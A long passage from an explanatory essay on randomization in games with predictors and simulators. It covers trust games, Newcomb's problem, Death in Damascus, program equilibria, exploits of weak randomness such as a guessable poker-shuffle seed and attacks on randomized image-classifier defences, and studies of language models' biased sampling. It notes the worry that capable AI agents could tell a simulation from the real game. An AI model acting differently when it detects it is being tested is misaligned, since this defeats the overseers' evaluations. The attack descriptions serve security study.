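Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 for pure-strategy simulation. If Bob always sent an honest robot, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, and he would then be tempted to send a thief. In equilibrium both mix, and the robot defects with some probability d. In thousands of dollars, trusting blindly earns Alice 20 − 120d, while simulating and walking out on thieves earns her 20(1 − d) − 2. The two are equal when d = 0.02. An honest robot earns Bob 20 and a thief earns him 100 times the probability that Alice trusts blindly, so he is indifferent when that probability is 0.2. Alice therefore simulates 80 percent of the time and expects $17,600, and Bob expects $20,000.

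If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate 80 percent of the time, because that figure depends only on Bob's payoffs, but Bob would send a thief half as often. Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2023 that cheap pure-strategy simulation creates this kind of equilibrium in every generalised trust game, except those with certain ties. In a generalised trust game, both players would gain if the simulated player could commit to a definite action.

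The result changes if the robot has a coin that Alice can't foresee. Bob can replace a fully honest robot with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time. Alice still expects 18.8 from trusting it, so she does, and Bob's expected payoff rises from 20 to 20.8. He can go further. When the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it is worth

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

to Alice. At p = 0.85 this just covers the $2,000 she paid to simulate. But she has already spent that money by the time she learns p, so she will trust any robot with p of at least 100/120, or about 83 percent. At that level Bob expects 33.3.

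A more honest robot earns Bob less whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly, so he has no reason to send one. Alice can work this out, and she doesn't simulate because doing so would now earn her at most zero before the fee. Bob then has no reason to send anything but a thief, so Alice walks out and both end with nothing.

Bob loses $20,000 here because Alice can't predict his coin flip, whereas in rock-paper-scissors he would lose every round if she could. He could recover the money by building a robot with no source of randomness, as long as Alice could check that it had none.

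### When simulation still helps

Kovařík and colleagues next let Alice trust the robot partially, for example by registering her business where taxes are higher but banks are safer. The robot can't tell whether she has done so.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

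Partial trust is worth 10p − 25(1 − p) = 35p − 25 to Alice, and full trust is still worth 120p − 100. Full trust is at least as good when 85p ≥ 75, that is, when p is at least 75/85, or about 88 percent. Bob now stops lowering p at this level, where he expects 29.4 from full trust. If he lowered it further, Alice would switch to partial trust and he could get at most 14.3.

At the 88 percent level, Alice expects $5,900 from trusting the robot, which is more than the $2,000 simulation fee. Bob gives her a reason to pay the fee by sending a thief with a small probability q. Simulating then saves her an average of $25,000q compared with partial trust without simulation, which equals the fee when q = 0.08. Bob is indifferent between his two robots when Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She then expects about $3,400 and he expects about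 $17,200. They no longer end with nothing, though both would do better still if Alice could foresee the coin flip.

Kovařík and colleagues generalize this example. Mixed-strategy simulation helps both players if some lower level of trust has a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust, and if full trust is valuable enough to the robot's owner. In the example, the ratio is 10/25 for partial trust and 20/100 for full trust. They also prove that mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium better for both players if the robot sees Alice's move before it acts (assuming it never picks a response when another would be better for both). Such a robot could rob everyone who trusts it partially and cooperate just often enough with those who trust it fully, so Alice would gain nothing from simulating.

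Coordination problems can also make simulation worthwhile. Suppose Alice and Bob must agree on one of two ventures. They prefer different ones, and each venture has its own trust problem. Bob can usually send a robot suited to Alice's favourite and sometimes send one suited to his own, which gives Alice a reason to simulate the robot. This works only if Bob's payoff is low enough when Alice joins a venture and then walks out.

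Cooperation sometimes depends on keeping the outcome of a random choice private. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice invites Bob to join a startup that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account with a random four-letter password, and Alice would get one chance to guess it. A correct guess would raise her payoff to 200 and cut his to −10, while a wrong one would send her to jail, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, she wouldn't try. But if she could easily run a pure-strategy simulation, she could learn the password, so Bob would refuse to join. With mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only that he picks the password at random. Kovařík and colleagues add a password to the partial-trust game to construct a case where mixed-strategy simulation helps both players and pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

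There is no simple general test for whether mixed-strategy simulation will help, because the question is NP-hard: a fast method for answering it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Even when a good outcome is possible, the option to simulate doesn't guarantee it. Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when Alice can simulate Bob's mixed strategy, because if Bob always sends the same robot, Alice learns nothing by paying to simulate him. In the partial-trust game, Bob may still always send a thief and Alice may still always walk out.

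All these results also assume that the robot Alice analyses is the one she will meet, and that this robot can't tell a simulation from the real game. The 2023 paper warns that the second assumption may be hard to meet as AI agents become more capable.

### Newcomb's problem and the coin

Alice responds to incentives and decides whether to look. Philosophers have mostly studied cases where the predictor has instead finished predicting and only the predicted agent still has a choice.

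The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the player to take only box B, and nothing if she expected the player to take both.

Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the action. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only box B. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Since the player can no longer change what is in the boxes, taking both is worth $1,000 more, however likely box B is to be full.

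A player can exploit a predictor who foresees the player's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the predictor fills box B whenever the player is more likely than not to take it alone, a player who does so with probability 0.51 will always find it full. The player will also collect the extra $1,000 in 49 percent of cases, for an average of $1,000,490. Bob used the same method when he sent a robot that was just honest enough.

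Nozick blocked randomizing by stipulating that the predictor leaves box B empty if she foresees a conscious decision to randomize. A player who tosses a fair coin then gets $500 on average. The predictor could also fill box B in proportion to the player's chance of taking it alone. A fair coin would then yield $500,500 on average, still much less than the $1,000,000 from taking only box B. Under either rule, an evidential theorist facing a perfect predictor takes only box B, without tossing a coin. A causal theorist takes both boxes under every rule, so she has no use for the coin.

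### Should you pay for a coin that Death can't foresee?

In Death in Damascus, a 1978 example by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you meet Death in Damascus and learn that he will come for you tomorrow. His appointment book already names the city where he predicted you would be, either Damascus or Aleppo, and he is almost never wrong. If you are in the other city, you survive.

Arif Ahmed's 2014 article "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to choose your city. Death can't foresee how it will land. Ahmed offers the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, restates his proof before arguing against its conclusion. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, let f be the fee, and let x be your probability that Death is waiting in Damascus. Causal decision theory gives these values:

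going to Aleppo: 10x

staying in Damascus: 10(1 − x)

tossing the coin: 5 − f

The values of the two cities always average 5, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. Paying for the coin is therefore never the best option, however small the fee.

Evidential decision theory recommends paying for the coin. Whether you go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, Death is almost certainly there, so each city is worth about 0. If you toss the coin, he is in the other city half the time. The usual proof against mixing fails here because the probabilities of the states depend on how you choose, so the coin's value isn't an average of the values of the two cities. Icard's version of the proof rules out only causal influence on the states, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether that is enough.

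Causal decision theory doesn't clearly recommend either city. The more you lean towards Aleppo, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better Damascus looks. On the usual causal account, you go back and forth until you are exactly undecided between the cities, with no inclination to pay for the coin. Harper thought that you have then become a chance device yourself. James Joyce, another causal theorist, holds that you may pick either city by any arbitrary tie-break. Lu concludes that you shouldn't pay a merchant for randomness you can produce for free. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that a version of this defence of causal decision theory by Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace miscalculates expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

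Free randomness is as good as the merchant's coin only if Death can't foresee it either. In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz separates four cases, depending on whether Death can foresee only the coin, only your own tie-break, both, or neither.

| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist's average | Evidential theorist's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − f |
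| Only the coin | 5 | 0 if she picks a city outright |
| Only the tie-break | apparently 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument needs the third case. Schwarz replies that causal decision theory doesn't recommend staying undecided there, because that would mean certain death and all three options look better. But none of the options is stable. If you are sure you will toss the coin, Death's location is no longer correlated with where you will end up, so going straight to Aleppo gives the same chance of survival without the fee. Schwarz tests this by supposing that the fee is the loss of both your arms. He concludes that the theory may have nothing to recommend in this case, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. One natural rule would favour tossing the coin.

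Lu doubts that the third case is coherent. He argues that even a perfect simulation of your deliberation would take Death only to the point where you are undecided, because what you do next looks random even to you. This doesn't seem to follow, since a choice can look random to the agent and still be easy to predict for someone with a copy of the agent. A program that breaks ties with a fixed rule, or with a generator whose seed the predictor knows, could actually face the third case, because a copy will break ties in the same way. The predictor could still be surprised if the program broke ties with a hardware device that measures a physical process.

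Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks. Both goalkeepers save 99 percent of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes her shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar on her hand. One goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles during the run-up, so the gadget clearly helps. The other decides as soon as she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks using the gadget against him would only scar her hand, and that Death is like this goalkeeper.

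An evidential theorist can answer by pointing to the results. If the second goalkeeper saves 99 percent of ordinary shots with his eyes closed and can't foresee what the gadget will do, then kickers who use the gadget score half the time and the others score 1 percent of the time. Lu accepts that causal theorists do badly in Ahmed's case if the case is possible and they have no free way to randomize, but he blames their situation rather than their theory.

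The two sides disagree less about how to design an agent than about what it should do once the prediction has been made, if it has no prior commitment to randomize. Before Death makes his prediction, a commitment to toss the coin would affect what he writes in his book, so a causal theorist would also pay for it. On either theory, a programmer who expects others to study copies of her program should give it a private source of randomness.

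### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

Nobody chooses to meet Death, so a causal theorist can say she was just unlucky. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case, Adversarial Offer, in which the causal theorist could walk away at no cost but doesn't. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. The seller's predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and both the buyer and the seller know this.

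If the buyer takes a box, it contains money with probability 0.25. On average the seller earns $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 and the buyer loses the same amount, so an evidential decision theorist declines.

A causal theorist reasons from her beliefs about what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would take box 1 or box 2, and p₀ her probability that the seller predicted she would take neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

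2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1

so at least one box is at least 50 percent likely to be full. That box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and she buys it. As soon as she has paid, she can infer that the seller probably foresaw her choice, and she regrets it.

The seller can profit with much lower accuracy. If she is right 60 percent of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal theorist then expects to gain at least 12.5 cents but loses 10 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

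In an extended version, the buyer can pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid seeing the boxes on Tuesday. A causal theorist knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays. She loses 20 cents for certain, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

In the basic offer, a buyer who chooses a box by a fair coin toss that the seller can't foresee gets a full one at least half the time, so she gains at least 50 cents on average instead of losing money. An evidential theorist would strictly prefer this to declining. A causal theorist values the toss at the average of the two boxes, so she never strictly prefers it to the box she considers better. If she breaks ties alphabetically, she will keep losing money.

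Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you know you will make it. Buying either box fails this test, because expecting to buy one makes the other look better. Declining also fails, because a buyer who expects to decline should think that both boxes are probably full. If the buyer has a private coin, choosing between the boxes by a fair toss passes.

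Like Nozick's predictor, the seller can respond to randomizing by leaving both boxes empty if she foresees it. No option is then ratifiable. An ordinary causal theorist might still avoid the loss, because a buyer who thinks the seller expects a coin toss will believe that the boxes are empty and keep her dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch for the coin and take the money out of the boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so the causal theorist goes back to picking a box directly and losing 25 cents on average.

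Causal theorists can also reply that anyone who follows the theory properly is unpredictable, but this can't be true of a deterministic program whose code the seller has. Another reply is to let the buyer use a range of probabilities and judge each box by the worst of them, as Γ-maximin does. If each box might be only 25 percent likely to be full, both look like losing purchases, so she declines. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better under every probability. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon appeals to risk aversion to answer a closely related case, though he accepts that this can't be a complete answer.

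Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the case devastating for orthodox causal decision theory, but they don't claim that evidential decision theory is free of problems. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential theorist would pay in advance to commit herself to taking only box B, yet she takes both once she sees what is in them. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, reject both theories in favour of functional decision theory, which has the agent ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results. An accurate prediction depends on that same procedure, so the agent takes only box B in Newcomb's problem and buys nothing from the seller, as an evidential agent would.

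### Programs that simulate each other

When two programs can read each other's code, simulation can support cooperation without an outside predictor. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A natural program would simulate its opponent playing against it and then copy the opponent's move. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on forever, so neither reaches a decision.

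Programs that simulate each other can avoid an endless chain of simulations by randomizing. A deterministic program can't stop the chain at, say, the tenth level, because each simulated copy receives the same input as the original, with no indication of its depth, and so does the same thing. Random draws can differ between levels, so they can end the chain. In 2019, Oesterheld described a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 5 percent, a chain of these programs is 20 runs long on average and exceeds 100 runs less than 1 percent of the time. The innermost copy cooperates, the copy above it does the same, and so on up to the real game, where both players always cooperate.

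A program that always defects does badly against Oesterheld's program, which cooperates with it only 5 percent of the time. The defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, when it could have had 3. With these payoffs, no program can average more than 3 against Oesterheld's as long as ε is less than one third. The random draws are there to end the regress, not to hide anything from the opponent, and they create a small chance of cooperating with a program that defects.

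With three players, the number of simulations can grow without limit because each program has to simulate two others. When ε is 5 percent, for example, each run starts 1.9 more on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program uses the first number below ε to work out how many steps remain, then simulates the others at earlier steps. Because they all read the same sequence, they count down together and stop.

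Shared randomness also makes it easier to enforce an agreement to randomize. Suppose two players agree that one will give way half the time. If she tosses a private coin, a simulation in which she refuses to give way doesn't show that she broke the agreement, since the coin may have landed that way. If the agreement says that she gives way whenever a shared random number is below 0.5, the other player's program can detect a violation from a single simulation and punish her. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves a folk theorem for programs with shared randomness. Roughly, these programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the other players could hold them to. Without shared randomness, programs can sustain only some of these outcomes.

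### Questions that defeat their own answers

Some questions about a program have no correct definite answer. For example, if a program asks a perfect predictor "Will I output 1?" and then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no, either answer is wrong.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano dealt with this in 2015 by inventing reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with whatever odds make its answers consistent.

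A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the probability is 0, and if it always answers no, the probability is 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes 70 percent of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer when the probability equals the threshold. This is the only consistent solution, so the oracle has to randomize.

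Two players who consult such an oracle about each other end up in a Nash equilibrium. In the penalty kick, the kicker should go right if the goalkeeper dives left more than half the time, and the goalkeeper should dive left if the kicker goes left more than one third of the time. Suppose each asks the oracle whether the other does so and acts on the answer. If both answers were fixed, at least one would be false. The answers are consistent only if the oracle says yes to the kicker two thirds of the time and to the goalkeeper half the time. The kicker then goes left one third of the time and the goalkeeper dives left half the time, which are the equilibrium probabilities. Neither player has to randomize, because the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

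## How opponents exploit weak or biased randomness

Private randomness protects an agent only if it is good enough. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Ann wins if the coins match, Bob wins if they differ, and the loser of each round pays the winner 1. If Ann shows heads 60 percent of the time, Bob can always show tails. He then wins 60 percent of the rounds, so Ann loses an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round.

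Bob has to notice the bias before he can exploit it. Over 100 rounds, a fair coin's share of heads typically strays about 5 points from 50 percent, so a share of 60 percent is fairly good evidence that Ann is biased. If she showed heads 51 percent of the time, he would need about 10,000 rounds for equally good evidence and would then gain only 0.02 per round.

Draws must have the right frequencies and be independent of earlier draws. People who try to be random tend to avoid repeating themselves. If Ann shows heads half the time overall but changes sides after 80 percent of rounds, Bob can bet on a change every time and gain 0.6 per round on average. He would miss this pattern if he only counted heads and tails.

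Ann's draws can pass both checks and still be predictable. If Bob can guess the seed of her pseudorandom generator, he can run the generator himself and win every round.

### A card shuffle with a guessable seed

In *Internet Gambling Exploit*, McGraw (1999) warned a security mailing list about a serious flaw in software that dealt online poker for real money. The software's maker, ASF, had published its shuffling code to show that the games were fair. McGraw and his colleagues read the code and worked out how to see every player's cards.

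Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999) describe how the attack worked. A deck of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. The program started each shuffle from a sorted deck and a new 32-bit seed, so it could produce only about 4 billion of them. It took the seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which reduced the possible shuffles to 86.4 million. By synchronizing their own clock with the server's, the attackers cut the possible shuffles to about 200,000, few enough for a PC to check during a hand.

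After the first round of betting, a cheating player knows five cards, two of his own and three on the table. Five cards can come up in about 312 million sequences, so a wrong shuffle almost never matches all five. The attackers' program tried seeds until one produced a shuffle that matched, then displayed everyone's cards and the cards still to come. After one success, it could set its clock more precisely and identify later shuffles in under a second.

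Even with a perfect seed, the shuffle would have been slightly biased, because it swapped each card in turn with a random card from anywhere in the deck. With three cards, this gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only six possible orders. Since 27 isn't divisible by 6, the orders can't be equally likely. Three of them come up 5 times in 27 and the other three 4 times, and the second card ends up on top 37 percent of the time. Swapping each card only with itself or a later one removes this bias, because it gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally likely sequences, one for each order.

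Arkin and colleagues didn't object to publishing the code, since a sound method stays safe even when everyone can read it. They recommended a 64-bit seed because a single PC of the time could try every 32-bit seed in little more than a day. A longer seed doesn't help, though, if it still comes from a clock the opponent can read.

### Image classifiers that rely on noise

Some image classifiers use randomness to defend against changes that are too small for a person to notice but can make the classifier give the wrong label. To find such a change, an attacker computes the gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's output, and uses it to adjust the image step by step. Several defences randomly crop, rescale or otherwise transform each image before classification, so the attacker can't predict the classifier's exact input.

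The attacker can get around this by averaging. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses a method called expectation over transformation. If x is the image, t a random transformation and f the classifier's output, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

When a classifier randomly transforms each image before classifying it, an attacker wants the direction that changes the average output fastest. That direction is the average of the ordinary gradients, one for each transformation. The attacker can therefore draw some transformations, average their gradients, take a step and repeat. This produces one altered image that fools the classifier under most transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to predict which one the classifier will draw.

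*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested models that label every pixel of an image, and found that attackers could cancel the benefit of a random-transformation defence by sampling the transformations ten times per step. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack that combined this method with others to cut the accuracy of one such defence to zero. Some of these defences had looked strong because their designers hadn't tested them rigorously enough. One came second in a 2017 competition, but according to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), its designers hadn't tested it against attackers who knew the transformations.

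In matching pennies, each of Bob's moves beats only one of Ann's, so he needs to know which move she will make. But suppose a defence chooses randomly between two transformations, and the same altered image fools the classifier 95 percent of the time under either. The attacker then doesn't need to know which transformation the defence will use. Randomizing helps a defender only if no single attack works against most of her options.

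Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by doing the averaging itself. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next most common p_B, then no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, if σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the safe distance R is 0.32. This holds even if the attacker knows the method and the amount of noise. In practice, software estimates the two probabilities from a sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

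The guarantee depends on the noise having the right distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the generator that supplies the noise. In their most damaging attack, they changed only the sign bit of each 64-bit number, so the noise was never negative. With less varied noise, the classifier can look more consistent than it is. If this raised the measured p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 and cut p_B to 0.01, the software would report a safe distance of 0.58 instead of 0.32.

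In a test on 500 small photographs, the attack caused the safe distance to be overstated by more than half in 28 percent of the cases where the label stayed the same, and by a factor of 81 in the worst case. Earlier measurements on another set of images suggest how dangerous such errors are. Attackers allowed to go 1.5 times beyond the true safe distance succeeded 17 percent of the time, and those allowed to go twice as far succeeded 53 percent. The standard tests for random-number generators, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did not detect the tampering at their default settings.

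This kind of attack requires access to the victim's software, but it has a precedent. Dahiya and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency pushed NIST to include a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in a standard. Researchers were questioning its soundness by 2005, yet the security company RSA made it the default in one of its cryptography libraries. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a secret programme to weaken encryption standards.

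### Language models as their own coin

A language model can fail to randomize as asked, even though it samples its words using a random-number generator. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The study tested nine probabilities and repeated each request 120 or 480 times per model, in separate conversations. When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the letter with the higher requested probability, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. For these three models, a request for 67 percent therefore had almost the same effect as a request for 99 percent.

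In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) had found the same pattern in eight earlier models, using 100 calls per setting. When asked to answer "1" with 49 percent probability, the models answered "0" nearly every time.

Models tend to favour some options even when all should be equally likely. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, made 200 calls to GPT-4o for each of several requests. GPT-4o returned 42 in 78 percent of calls for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97 percent of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85 percent of coin flips. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 about half the time.

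The bias also depends on the wording and the task. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 chose almost evenly among the integers from −10 to 10 when asked in English but collapsed completely when asked in Chinese. Most models did well at making up random four-digit PINs, but models mostly fail broader tests. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions with a separate request for each number, and ten failed on all 15. Most models also failed in *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which has 448 tasks.

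An opponent can exploit an agent's biased choices. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability, because an attacker was watching. An even split would let the attacker succeed 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70 percent of the time and server D 0.1 percent of the time, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. The attacker's success rate against the three models ranged from 96.6 to 99.9 percent.

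West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play 500 ten-round games against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities but not the moves it sampled. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives each 70-billion-parameter version's win percentage minus its loss percentage. A base model is trained only to predict text, and Llama-Instruct is the version Meta trained further to follow instructions.

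| | Even mixing | Base model | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | −15 | −50 |
| Hide-and-seek | +71 | +51 | −38 |

### Why knowing the odds is not enough

Models can often describe the right probabilities even when they don't sample from them accurately. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the requested and actual distributions on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-4o's average error over five tasks was 0.52 when it gave one draw per call, but 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single reply.

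Writing "70 percent" is an ordinary answer with one correct form, but choosing an option 70 percent of the time requires precise scores. To do this in a single token at temperature 1, the model must score that option ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the alternative. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 between the top two scores. With a gap of 14, the second option comes up about once in 1.2 million draws. A 70–30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

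Changing the temperature can't fix a model that ranks the options wrongly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68 percent. A higher temperature moves this closer to 50 percent and a lower one closer to 100, so no setting gets it below 50. Across 100 distributions of kinds the model hadn't trained on, choosing the best temperature for each removed only 19 percent of the error.

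Reasoning before answering doesn't solve the problem either, because separate runs tend to reach the same conclusion. Foster also had his six models play a version of matching pennies in which one player wins a much larger prize for matching on one side than on the other. In equilibrium, that player still chooses each side half the time. When the prize was largest, all six models chose the side with the larger prize at least 95 percent of the time, much like human players in an earlier experiment. An opponent who expected this could earn about 30 percent more than in equilibrium. Several models worked out the equilibrium correctly and then picked one action anyway. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would flip a coin in equilibrium and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

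Like the penalty kicker, a player who faces an equilibrium opponent and chooses only once loses nothing by breaking a tie between equally good moves in a predictable way. But a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. If they all break the tie in the same way, an opponent who has watched some of them can predict the rest.

### How post-training narrows the choice

Base models are less predictable than post-trained models because text prediction trains them to match how likely each possible continuation is. Developers then post-train them on example answers, human preferences or tasks with checkable results. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and its base version for a random digit from 0 to 9 and compared the probabilities they gave to each digit. The base version gave each digit between 5 and 14 percent, while the post-trained version gave one digit 66 percent.

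Part of the explanation is that the proof against coin flips applies to reward as well as utility. A model trained to maximize expected reward does best by always giving the answer with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this objective causes the collapse. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which works against the collapse but doesn't remove its cause.

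Training on example answers also narrows the output, so reward can't be the whole explanation. Jang and colleagues measured the error of a model called OLMo-2 at each stage of its training. The error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect in another model family.

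The narrowing is widespread. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the instruction-tuned model chose numbers less evenly than its base model in all 15 pairs that could be compared. The narrowing also depends on context. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that the output of five post-trained models was much less varied when they wrote the assistant's part of a conversation than when they wrote the user's.

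### Giving a model a better coin

Showing a model its own earlier choices brings the frequencies closer to the target but makes the choices less independent. When Foster did this in runs of ten choices that should have been 50–50, five of the six models came close to an even split overall, but they switched letters 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's runs contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in only about 12. An opponent who knew this pattern could predict the tenth choice in every run from the first nine.

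An external random-number tool works much better. In Foster's test with stated probabilities, it cut the models' average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what perfect sampling would give with that many draws. But in the matching-pennies game, the models chose whether to use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions when the prizes were equal, but in only 7 percent when one was larger. An opponent could still gain 4 to 14 percent over the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used the tool most of the time, and Foster found no clear gain for an opponent against them.

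The tool also needs a good seed. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to make the draw, the system running the code appeared to reset the seed for each call, so the results hardly varied. Telling the models to seed the generator from the current time helped, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so, and calls made almost simultaneously could still give biased results. A clock seed also has the same weakness as the poker shuffle if an opponent can estimate when the call was made. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls.

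If no tool is available, a prompt can help. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then calculate their choice from it. For example, the characters in "k7Qz" have the ASCII codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. For a fair coin, the model could choose heads if the total is even and tails if it is odd, so this string gives tails. For a 30–70 choice, it could divide the total by 100 and pick the 30% option if the remainder is below 30. Here the remainder is 65, so it would pick the 70% option.

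Adding up the codes cancels much of the bias in individual characters. Suppose each code is even with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that the total of n codes is even is then

½ + ½ × 0.2ⁿ

which is 60 percent for one character but only 50.08 percent for four. Misaki and Akiba prove that longer strings also reduce the error under weaker assumptions, as long as no character is too predictable.

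They tested five models, with ten sets of 100 trials for each task. On a 30–70 choice, the method cut DeepSeek-R1's error by 98 percent, to about the level of an ordinary pseudorandom generator. A model using the method also roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that looked for patterns in its moves, with an average score close to zero over matches of 100 games. It scored lower when it was simply told to play at random.

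Jang and colleagues had less success prompting GPT-4o to follow a sampling algorithm, which reduced its error only from 0.52 to 0.48. The algorithm started from a single number that the model was supposed to pick at random, but the model favoured certain numbers. A string spreads the randomness over many characters, but models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong, and some use only the first character. Anyone who can read the model's reasoning, or rerun the model with the same seed, can also work out its choice.

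Developers can partly train out the bias. Arabi and colleagues rewarded their small model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalized those it produced too often. For the coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, the probability of heads fell from 68 percent to 4 percent. Training also cut the error by 36 percent on kinds of distribution not included in its training, with almost no change in the model's general abilities.

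If the right probabilities are known in advance, Foster recommends specifying them and supplying a random-number device. A developer can prevent the model from ignoring the device by having an ordinary program make the draw from a generator with a secret seed and carry out the result.

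## Random choice as a substitute for memory

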